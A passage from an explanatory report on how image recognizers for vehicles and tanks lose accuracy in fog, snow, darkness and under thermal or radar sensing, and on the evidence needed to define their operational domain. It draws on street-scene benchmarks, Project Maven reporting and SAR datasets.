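The description "trained on clear streets" is less accurate for these networks than for DeepLabv2, because the large collections used to train them contain some pictures of fog and snow, though far fewer than of good weather, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*. Li and colleagues also trained their network on ACDC's 1,600 bad-weather training pictures, without the labels. It scored 75.7 on the bad-weather test set, compared with 38.0 for DeepLabv2 and 78.4 for the best network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained with all the labels.

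The new method in *ICM* improved results mainly in fog and snow. Li and colleagues suspect that it works less well on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart. Their network also scored 77.4 for sky, below the 95.6 of an earlier method with a lower average.

Training on night pictures doesn't remove the difficulty. *LiDSeg* (2026), which presents an efficient network, reports 54.9 to 56.0 at night even after training on all four ACDC conditions. The paper suggests that this is because fog, rain and snow mostly weaken and scatter light in a similar way across the color channels, so one kind of correction suits all three, but darkness needs a different one. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the score includes regions that the annotators could identify only from the matching clear picture or the video.

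*WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a question in words, by asking them to mark the part of the picture that answers the question. The models did substantially worse in bad weather. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) also describes severe loss of performance as common among large pretrained models.

### Finding vehicles instead of labeling pixels

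A tank recognizer is closer to an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it. Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right, and AP averages precision as the detector reports more and more of the objects. Here, a report counts as right if its box and the true box have an IoU of at least 50%.

Sakaridis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, an older detector, on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC. Its average precision (AP) over eight kinds of road user was 25.9 on pictures taken in clear conditions and 20.8 on those taken in bad weather or at night. AP was 14.4 at night, 19.7 in fog, 23.9 in rain and 29.2 in snow, so the detector did better in snow than in clear conditions. For cars alone, AP was 51.9 across the four adverse conditions and 45.4 in clear ones.

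The snow routes may have had easier traffic than the routes behind the clear score, which covers all four conditions, so the scores don't show that snow helps. The labels may also matter. Annotators can label a building hidden by fog because it appears in the matching clear picture. A car hidden by fog was probably somewhere else on the day of the clear drive, so unless it shows up in the video, nobody labels it and the detector isn't penalized for missing it. Tanks also move, so a tester who labels fog pictures by eye could undercount the misses in the same way. Recording where the tanks are when taking the pictures is safer.

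Newer detectors score much higher. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), which uses large pretrained networks to adapt detectors to new conditions, lists AP scores of about 45 to 56 in fog and 38 to 52 in snow for several methods on ACDC's smaller validation set. Scores for single categories are erratic. One detector averaged 51.1 in snow but scored zero for riders. The night pictures in that set contain no buses, so they can't be used to test whether a detector finds buses at night.

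ACDC also leaves out combinations such as rain at night. *Bridge* (2026) uses a test closer to what the tank team needs. It trains a detector on 19,395 sunny daytime pictures, then tests it on clear nights, rainy nights, rainy dusks and foggy days. A second test uses drone pictures of vehicles, with 8,881 clear ones for training and separate test sets for fog, darkness and extreme darkness.

### Why simulated weather is weaker evidence

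Real pictures of bad weather are scarce partly because people don't take many photos when it's foggy, a researcher told Communications of the ACM's *Clearing Up the Picture*. Software can add fog, rain or darkness to clear pictures that already have labels, which is useful for training up to a point. The same article describes a network whose score on one set of foggy pictures rose from 34.6% to 46.8% after it learned from simulated fog of increasing density. Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector with extra pictures of military vehicles from an image generator, but still tested it on real photographs. Its AP rose by up to 8 points when it had only eight real pictures of each vehicle to learn from.

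The results for rain are mixed. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks to street pictures. People rated its output as more realistic than that of three rival methods. When simulated rain made up 30% of the training pictures, a version of SegFormer scored about 10 points higher on roads and 13 points higher on sidewalks in real rain. A modern object detector showed no consistent gain from any mixture of training pictures tested.

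Simulated weather is an even less reliable test, because it includes only the effects that somebody programmed. Earlier rain simulators drew streaks but left the ground dry. Tijink and colleagues found that adding reflections as well as streaks caused the largest further drop in segmentation scores, so a test with streaks alone would have missed much of the problem. Their simulator leaves out drops on the lens, which are common in ACDC's images of real rain. Simulated darkness has similar gaps. A daytime photograph with its brightness turned down still shows the sun's shadows and lacks most of the noise that a camera produces at night.

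Different simulators can also give conflicting results for the same network. In the tests by Tijink and colleagues, one rain simulator pushed segmentation scores far below those on real rain, while two others left them near the clear-weather level. An engineer with only one of these simulators could have concluded that rain was disastrous or that it hardly mattered, depending on which one it was. Tests on simulated fog can mislead too. Sakaridis and colleagues took several methods developed on simulated fog, applied them to ACDC with the same settings, and found that some did worse than no adaptation.

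Pettersen and Zhu (2026) make better use of simulation in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*. They increase the intensity of a simulated condition step by step until a detector fails, and average the failure points over many pictures. Faster R-CNN failed at 71.9% of the maximum intensity on average over seven conditions, and two versions of the faster YOLO detector failed at about 43%. Training on simulated weather raised the failure point at first, but too much of it lowered robustness again. The method is an inexpensive way to compare detectors and find weak spots. It can't supply the limit for a written domain, because no one can convert a software setting into metres of visibility without comparing the simulated fog with real fog.

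### Better models and the case for dropping the restriction

The fog scores could support the view that the restriction is outdated. SIFR had no labeled pictures of fog to learn from, yet it scored 83.7 in fog, compared with 78.5 on Mapillary, a large and varied collection of street pictures. The comparison is loose because the two collections differ in difficulty, but fog evidently wasn't a special obstacle for SIFR. A rule against using it in fog might therefore do more harm than good.

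For that network on those streets, this is a good argument for adding fog to the domain. The argument depends entirely on people having collected and labeled real pictures of fog and run the test. Scores in one condition are a poor guide to scores in another. CMFormer scores 8 points higher than HGFormer in fog but 19 points lower at night, so an engineer who had only the fog scores would have chosen the worse network for night use. Clear-weather scores are no more reliable. Sakaridis and colleagues found that HRNet did very well on Cityscapes but poorly on ACDC until they trained it on ACDC's pictures.

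A smaller average loss is also a poor guide to performance in any one condition. SIFR averages about 73 over the four conditions but scored only 58 at night. An mIoU of 83.7 doesn't measure how often the network misses a vehicle, so anyone adding fog to the domain still has to measure the miss rate in fog.

The results are also hard to carry over to tanks, mainly because of range. With a wide-angle camera that spreads 90 degrees over 1,920 pixels, a car 4.5 metres long, seen from the side at 30 metres, is about 144 pixels wide. A tank 7 metres long at 1,000 metres, the far end of the invented team's domain, is about 7 pixels wide. Fog also removes far more contrast at that range than across a street. This effect may already appear on streets. After training on fog, DeepLabv3+ scored 83.8 for cars, 53.5 for people and 32.1 for riders, and Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that small, distant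 objects suffer from both low contrast and low resolution. Town streets also have lamps and headlights at night, which open grassland doesn't, and their vehicles aren't camouflaged.

The street results still give the tank team a good reason to start from a large pretrained network. They also suggest testing in fog and snow before testing at night, because the recognizer is more likely to succeed in those conditions. Suppose the team photographs tanks and empty fields on many foggy days, and the new recognizer meets its target miss rate at up to 300 metres when visibility is at least 1 kilometre (invented figures). The team can then add fog to the domain, within those limits on range and visibility. It would need a separate test for tanks at 600 metres in the same fog.

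## Two military recognizers that failed under new conditions

Two American military cases are closer to the tank team's problem than street tests are, although officials have released only a few figures about each. In one, the Air Force changed the sensor and the viewing angle. In the other, the Army took software trained mostly on desert images and used it in a country with snow.

### A missile recognizer and a new viewing angle

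In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognizer. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, with a view from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy in the second case at "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

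Simpson didn't say how many images there were or how many kinds of object the program had to choose from. If there were four kinds, random guessing would also have scored 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from his account which change reduced accuracy the most. Simpson was talking about a test, although Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions".

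He mentioned no change in weather or light. A domain that listed only "clear daylight" could therefore have allowed the program to be used on the second set of data. The same problem could arise with tanks. A side view shows a tank's tracks, wheels and turret profile, while an overhead view shows mainly its roof. The tank team's invented domain deals with this by requiring a view from ground level and the same camera as in the tests. But it doesn't specify the number of tanks. If every test photograph shows one tank, the team hasn't tested the recognizer on ten tanks parked close together.

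### How confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

The program's 90% confidence worried Simpson more than its 25% accuracy. A user who knows a program is unsure can check its answer, but this program gave wrong answers with high confidence. Its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it was right, had failed along with its accuracy.

Confidence comes from the program's scores for the possible answers. With only two answers, "tank" and "no tank", the formula used by the Army's 2017 network reduces to

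confidence in the higher-scoring answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Nothing in the formula measures whether the picture resembles the training pictures.

Training also favors wide gaps. The usual procedure assigns each training picture a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the program's confidence in the right label. The penalty is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%, so the procedure keeps widening the gaps even after the program gets every training label right. It doesn't penalize high confidence on kinds of pictures missing from the training set.

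An unfamiliar picture can also produce a wide gap between the scores. Each score is roughly a weighted sum of features the network measures, such as edges and dark patches. Suppose a daytime picture gives a gap of 2.2. If a picture from a higher-contrast sensor has the same features at twice the strength, the gap doubles to 4.4 and the confidence rises from 90% to almost 99%, whether or not the picture contains a tank.

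Many unfamiliar pictures instead have weak features, which shrink the gap and lower the confidence. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but high confidence is weak evidence that a picture is inside the domain.

### What a confidence threshold lets through

To check calibration, testers group a recognizer's answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. The table below shows this for the tank recognizer, using invented numbers and, for simplicity, only three levels of confidence. The daytime total comes from the team's first test, in which 950 of 1,000 answers were right, and the night total uses the 40% accuracy assumed earlier.

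| Stated confidence | Day: pictures | Day: right | Night: pictures | Night: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 693 (99%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |
| 90% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 350 | 130 (37%) |
| 77% | 100 | 77 (77%) | 250 | 90 (36%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

By day the calibration is perfect. At night the average confidence is still 90%, only 5 points lower than by day, but accuracy has fallen by 55 points. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

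E = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|, summed over the groups

where n is the number of pictures in a group and N is the total. Here E is 0 by day and about 50 percentage points at night.

Suppose the team tries to keep the system to the conditions in which it was tested by accepting only answers with at least 95% confidence. By day, 700 answers pass and 7 of them are wrong. At night, 400 pass and 220 are wrong. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because even the most confident group of night answers is right less than half the time.

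The team could also try to correct the confidences. One standard method divides all the scores by a constant, which testers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out pictures. A constant chosen with daytime pictures is right only for daytime. In this example no constant would work at night, because the higher of two confidences can't be less than 50% and the recognizer is right only 40% of the time at night. To prevent its use at night, the team needs something other than its confidence, such as a clock, a light meter or a monitor that compares each new image with the training images.

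### Project Maven in Ukraine

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. It now also supplies Maven Smart System, a platform that shows detections from drones and satellites on a map, along with many other kinds of data. The company Palantir built most of the platform.

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Bloomberg. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, repeats Bloomberg's figures that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same 84% and 60% but applies them to "objects" in general. It adds that the soldiers were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training images were mostly of deserts.

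Neither account gives the number of images, the date of the test, the sensors or the false alarm rate. Without the number of images, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 30%. The 95% Wilson interval would be 15% to 52% if the test used 20 images, and 27% to 33% if it used 1,000. It's also unclear whether "snow" means falling snow or snow on the ground.

The test images behind the 60% figure may include snowy ones. If a fifth of them were snowy, Maven's accuracy on the rest would have been 67.5%. The most important missing figure is the soldiers' accuracy in snow. Without it, a commander can't tell how much handing the job to people would improve accuracy when it snows.

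Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognize tanks, to tell intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets, or to pick out objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

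Snow was therefore only one of several changes. The vehicles, the landscape and the damage to the vehicles were new too. The algorithms would still have been poor at recognizing tanks in spring, because the weather did not cause the whole drop in performance.

The Army responded by collecting satellite images of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them on those images. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that some of this retraining happened overnight, but the whole effort took longer. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, the corps was frequently passing locations of possible targets to Ukraine by May, about three months after the invasion. Retraining evidently helped, but Manson gives no final scores for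 tanks or snow. If the test behind Bloomberg's 30% came after the retraining, snow was still a serious problem.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes another case in which soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it for a wider range of weather. The corps tested new versions in exercises every 90 days, which is fast for military equipment. But the warning came from soldiers who happened to notice the problem, and they were much more likely to spot false alarms on their screens than tanks the algorithm had missed.

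Maven's early record is another reason to distrust a single accuracy figure. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections in the early Somalia deployment were wrong. Both figures may be correct, since they come from different places and may measure different things.

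### People guided by the software

People review Maven's detections before the Army uses them, and an earlier trial suggests that such review can help a lot. In October 2021 Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps's work on AI targeting, described a test in which software narrowed down the data and analysts checked what it found. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports accuracy of 44% for the software alone, about 85% for people alone and over 95% for people using the software to decide where to look. The time needed fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour, because analysts no longer had to search all 700 square kilometres.

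On these figures, a recognizer that is wrong more than half the time can still be very useful. The corps was also using the software outside its original setting, in an exercise that month that applied it to satellite images instead of drone video (Defense One, 2021).

It is less clear what the percentages measure. The magazine calls them "precision", which technically means the share of reports that are right. If they are precision in that sense, 56% of the software's reports were false alarms, and the analysts threw out most of them. But if 44% is the share of targets the software found, the analysts must also have searched places it hadn't flagged, because the team found more than 44%.

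An analyst who checks only the places the software flags can remove false alarms but can't recover missed tanks, which matters in bad weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area contains 100 tanks. In clear weather the software flags 90 of them and the analysts confirm 95% of those, so the team finds about 86. In snow the software flags only 30. The tanks are also harder for the analysts to make out, so they confirm 80% of those and the team finds 24. Even perfect analysts would find only 30 unless they went back to searching the whole area.

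Having people and software each search everything is safer but slower, and it helps less in bad conditions. If each misses 60% of tanks in fog and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But fog that hides a distant tank from the software usually hides it from the analyst too. If they miss exactly the same tanks, the team still misses 60%.

Review also takes time. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that the corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people. If all 20 reviewed targets at once, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This habit may be reasonable when the detections are usually right, but an analyst who keeps it in snow adds very little as a check.

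The 2021 result is a good reason to pair people with recognizers in the conditions of that trial. Before relying on such pairs in snow, the Army would have to test them in snow, giving analysts as much time per image as they get in actual use.

### Maven in 2025 and 2026

Maven's use has grown much faster than the public evidence about its accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users in 2026, up from more than 20,000 in May 2025. It also reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

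Official claims about Maven have mostly been about speed. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven's image recognition, told a 2025 conference that in an exercise one unit had cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes. CSIS argues that the platform speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates.

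Testing appears to have become more formal. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has written evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that typically describes a model's purpose and test results. By then it had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. A model card would be a good place to record a recognizer's operational domain, but the agency doesn't appear to have published Maven's accuracy by weather or terrain.

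The US military has collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships, and officials have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that its accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want. Some drone boats have only one camera, and she explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. A domain for such a boat would have to cover sea conditions and the number of cameras as well as the weather.

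Better detection also doesn't guarantee better strikes. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This is weak evidence that Maven made things worse, because the military still classifies the number of strikes Maven aided. The article describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. US forces attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but even a perfect vehicle recognizer can't identify the people inside.

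## Thermal and radar images of tanks

Thermal cameras work in the dark, radar works in the dark and through cloud, and armies use both to look for vehicles. People therefore often suggest changing the sensor when told not to use the recognizer at night. Neither sensor needs daylight, but both are affected by conditions that hardly matter to an ordinary camera, such as how recently the tank's engine ran for a thermal camera, or how steeply the sensor points down for radar. The daytime tests covered none of these conditions, so a new sensor needs its own operational domain and its own tests.

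### What a thermal camera measures

An ordinary camera records light that a scene reflects. A thermal camera records infrared radiation that the scene emits, usually at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 14 micrometres. As *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) explains, the amount depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect radiator. Over all wavelengths together, each square metre emits

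M = ε × σ × T⁴

where ε is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. If steel at 27°C and grass at 17°C have the same emissivity, the steel emits about 15% more. For a difference of one degree, the figure is about 1.4%.

A tank's thermal image depends on what has happened to it over the past few hours. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-warmed surfaces as the parts that can make a vehicle stand out, and notes that special coatings can weaken or break up the pattern. A tank that has just driven has a hot engine deck and warm tracks, while one parked since yesterday has neither, and on a sunny day its brightest part may be the side facing the sun. A recognizer trained only on tanks with running engines could learn to rely on the hot engine deck and miss the parked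 tank.

Weather also affects thermal images. Rain cools the tank and the ground and brings their temperatures closer together, and wind brings both closer to the temperature of the air. According to *FM 34-81-1*, a US Army manual on battlefield weather, an overcast sky tends to limit the heating of inactive targets and shorten the range of thermal sights.

### Thermal crossover

Thermal crossover is the time when an object and its background give off about the same amount of infrared radiation, so that the object fades from the image. It typically happens twice a day, in the morning and in the evening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thin steel skirts along a parked tank's sides are at 24°C at 18:00 and the soil behind them is at 18°C. If the steel cools by 3 degrees an hour and the soil by 1 degree, both reach 15°C at 21:00. From 20:30 to 21:30 they differ by a degree or less. A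 good thermal camera can register a difference that small, but patches of soil may differ from one another by as much.

By 23:00 the skirts are 4 degrees colder than the soil, so they look darker than the ground instead of brighter. Thick armor cools more slowly, so for a while it stays brighter than the ground after the skirts have turned darker. A running engine stays bright throughout.

Developers can prepare a recognizer for some changes in thermal contrast. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, inverted some training pictures at random, so their detector learned from both bright and dark vehicles. But inversion flips the whole picture, while crossover flips only the parts that have no heat source of their own.

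Crossover also makes the domain hard to specify, because the timing of crossover changes with the weather, the season and the ground. A rule against use between 20:30 and 21:30 might be right one evening and wrong the next. Armed forces already have people who forecast such conditions. *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, an Air Force training text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), teaches weather forecasters to estimate first the contrast between target and background, and then how the atmosphere alters the image before it reaches the aircrew. The tank team could restrict a thermal recognizer by forecast contrast instead of by time of day, if it had tested the recognizer at different levels of contrast.

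Low contrast is also a problem outside thermal crossover. *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (Kim and An, 2025) describes errors that detectors make in thermal images taken at night: they miss small objects, confuse one class with another and draw several boxes around the same object.

### The US Army's day-and-night database

The largest public collection of thermal images of military vehicles comes from the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate. It contains 207 gigabytes of infrared video and 106 gigabytes of ordinary video, filmed in a desert by day and by night. Descriptions of it list between 8 and 13 kinds of vehicle, including the T-72 tank. Each vehicle drove around a 100-metre circle at 10 miles an hour so that the camera recorded it from every side. The crew repeated this at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, in steps of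 500.

This database is much closer to the tank team's problem than street scenes are, and it records the range and time of day for every video. But the vehicles were driving, so their engines were running. A recognizer's score on the database is weak evidence of how well it would recognize a tank that has stood cold all night, or tanks on wet grass or snow.

Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a detector on four of the vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres, by day and by night. Its mean average precision (AP averaged over the kinds of vehicle) was 99.6% on other frames from those distances, but 37.7% at 3 kilometres. It found 99.5% of the T-72 tanks at the training distances and 61.8% at 3 kilometres.

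A tank looks only a sixth narrower at 3 kilometres than at 2.5 kilometres, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop in score. The 99.6% is probably inflated, as scores on random splits tend to be. The database has one video per vehicle for each distance and time of day, so test frames from the distances used in training must come from the same videos as the training frames. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, warn that much earlier work on this database has the same flaw. The 3-kilometre test used new videos as well as a new distance, and both probably lowered its score.

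Safdar and colleagues collected other results, which differ widely. Two older detectors trained on videos taken at 4 to 4.5 kilometres scored about 95% at that range and under 4% at 5 kilometres. A network designed to pick out moving vehicles scored 95% at 5 kilometres after the same training, but motion doesn't help find a parked tank. Safdar and colleagues also list 85.5% for their own detector after training at 1 to 2 kilometres and testing at 2.5 to 3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the 37.7% figure, and they don't explain the difference.

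At 5 kilometres, the team's thermal detector scored 99.5% at night and 88.3% by day. One likely reason is that the desert sun heats rocks and sand until they resemble vehicles in thermal images. A daylight-only rule suits the team's original recognizer, but it would restrict the thermal detector to the hours when it performs worse.

Mital and colleagues changed the viewing angle instead of the distance. They used only night images at 1,000 to 2,000 metres, trained the detector on vehicles seen from the front or rear, and tested it on the same vehicles seen from the side. It scored about 90% on the side views, and 96.1% after they added computer-generated side views to the training. The loss was much smaller than at 3 kilometres, but the front and side views came from the same drives, with the same desert and warm engines.

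The team can't simply feed thermal images to its existing recognizer, either. In *Meta-UDA*, VS, Poster and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on the database's ordinary images and tested it on the thermal ones. Across all distances it scored 5.2%, compared with 71.4% for their upper bound. It scored 32.2% at 1,000 metres and zero at 5,000 metres. Their method for adapting the detector with unlabeled thermal images raised the overall score only to 9.1%.

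### Infrared images from a new place

Newer detectors still lose accuracy when infrared images come from an unfamiliar source. Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO trained a modern detector on three collections of thermal drone images of civilian vehicles. They tested it on held-out images from those collections and on two collections not used in training. The scores below are stricter than those for the Army database because they average over several levels of required overlap, up to 95%.

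| Test images | No training images from that source | With real infrared training images from it |
|---|---|---|
| The three familiar collections | 63.3 | – |
| Kust4K, with similar views | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| VTUAV, from drones at 5 to 20 metres | 25.6 | 52.3 |

All five collections use the same infrared band, so "thermal camera, 8 to 14 micrometres" would accurately describe them all. VTUAV's drones flew much lower than most of the others, and the vehicles in its pictures appear larger and from a different angle.

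Eker and colleagues also tried replacing real infrared pictures from the new places with ordinary photographs that image generators had converted to infrared. Their best single method raised the score to 60.1 on Kust4K, and on VTUAV the best result was 41.6, still well below what real infrared pictures achieved. Just turning the photographs gray raised the scores to 59.3 and 33.7. Much of the original loss therefore came from unfamiliar scenes and viewpoints and had little to do with heat. The detector did worse with one generator's pictures than with no new pictures, because that generator moved some vehicles out of the boxes that marked them. None of the generators could determine which engines had been running, since an ordinary photograph doesn't record that.

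### How radar makes a picture of a tank

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. A computer combines echoes from many points along the flight path to obtain fine detail that would otherwise need an antenna far longer than the aircraft. The radar supplies its own radiation, so it works as well in darkness as in daylight. At a frequency of 9.6 gigahertz the waves are 3.1 centimetres long, more than a thousand times the width of a typical cloud droplet, and they pass through cloud with little loss. Heavy rain, whose drops are much larger, weakens them more.

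A tank in a radar image is a cluster of bright spots, where its corners and edges reflect the waves back, with a dark shadow behind. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, explains why this pattern is so changeable. Reflections from nearby parts of the tank add together or cancel out, depending on the exact distance each has travelled. For example, two equal reflectors 25 centimetres apart, side by side and at the same distance from the radar, produce echoes that reinforce each other. If the tank turns by just under 2 degrees, the round trip to one reflector becomes half a wavelength longer than the trip to the other, so the echoes cancel and the bright spot goes dark, although the turn would hardly show in a photograph.

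A tank's radar pattern also changes when the crew turns the turret, opens a hatch or attaches fuel drums, toolboxes or shovels, and crews can put up netting that scatters radar. The written operating domain for a radar system can leave out daylight, but it has to cover the angle of view, the state of the vehicle and the ground around it.

### The conditions in the MSTAR program

In the 1990s, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force ran a program called MSTAR to recognize military vehicles in radar images. They took radar images of vehicles in Alabama in 1995 and in Florida in 1996, and released many of them. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, sorts the conditions that vary between the images into three groups.

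| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Target | Kind of vehicle, version, individual vehicle, position of turret, gun and hatches, fuel drums, added armor |
| Sensor | Depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar looks), artificial noise |
| Environment | Which of the collections the image comes from |

This is a useful template for defining an operational domain because it separates what the enemy controls from what the user controls. However, the environment row covers little, and many combinations of vehicle and angle have no images.

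The program distinguished tests close to the training conditions from tests further away. In the standard test, a recognizer learns from images at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on images of the same kinds of vehicle at 15 degrees. The "extended operating conditions" differ more from the training conditions, for example in the angle, the version of the vehicle or which parts are hidden. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that recognizers that compare a new image with measured examples can handle only the scenarios in their reference collection. The program's preferred approach was to use a three-dimensional model of each vehicle to calculate its expected radar image in a new situation. Such a model could provide a physical basis, which a trained network lacks, for extending results from tested conditions to untested ones.

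Most researchers since then have instead trained networks on the images, and these networks score about 99% on the standard test. In *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, Banas, Hill and colleagues consider that test overly optimistic because the two sets of images are so similar. Shaya (2026) gives stronger evidence in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* He blacked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a network to name the vehicle that had been there. The network was right 73.3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten kinds.

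The ground in MSTAR is a confounder, as the weather is in the tank legend, but in MSTAR its effect has been measured. The network doesn't depend entirely on the ground, since one given only the vehicle scored 98.5%. But a developer who knows only the 99% score can't tell how much accuracy the network would lose on other ground.

### Losses on harder radar images

A Chinese military university designed ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, to be harder. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes drone radar images of 40 kinds of civilian vehicle, taken at four depression angles and in five kinds of scene. The team tested ten recognizers under various changes in conditions. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a general image network, and SARATR-X, which its developers pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

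| Change between training and test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarization (the orientation of the waves) | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Side of the vehicle that faces the radar | 21.1 | 26.4 |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 |

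The random split had about three times as many training images as the others, which accounts for some of the gap. In another test, with only 18,071 training images but no change of conditions, the two networks scored 81.6% and 85.2% on 50 kinds of vehicle. A shortage of images might therefore lower scores by 10 or 15 points, far less than a change of scene or angle does. None of the ten recognizers scored above 33.6% on new scenes.

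The drone flew mostly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain or snow. The 96% is therefore good evidence that radar recognition works at night, but no evidence of how well it works in heavy rain, even though people often call radar an all-weather sensor.

Shaya repeated the change of scene and got 96.8% on the training scenes and 22.8% on new ones. When he hid the background, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar ground had been misleading the network. Most of the drop in accuracy remained, perhaps because buildings and trees also cast radar shadows over the vehicles or add their own echoes. Pretraining on a large collection, which helped a lot with street scenes, didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X relied on the background even more than ConvNeXt did.

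He also measured how much accuracy fell at unfamiliar depression angles, holding the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89% accurate at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

An army may have images of most vehicles at a given angle but lack images of a few. Shaya simulated this by training a network on 30 kinds of vehicle at two angles and on 10 other kinds at only one of them. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network's accuracy on those 10 at the missing angle was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the training set had no images of any vehicle at that angle. It mislabeled nearly 90% of the images of those 10 at the missing angle as one of the other 30 kinds. Shaya calls these errors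 confident, but he reported only the names the network chose, not its confidence in them.

His remedy uses the depression angle, which a radar operator always knows. Software can compare it with the angles in the training images for each kind of vehicle and pass the picture to an analyst when the gap is too large. This check requires no judgement about the picture itself, but it would not help with an unfamiliar scene.

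### A fall from 93% to 41% that doesn't check out

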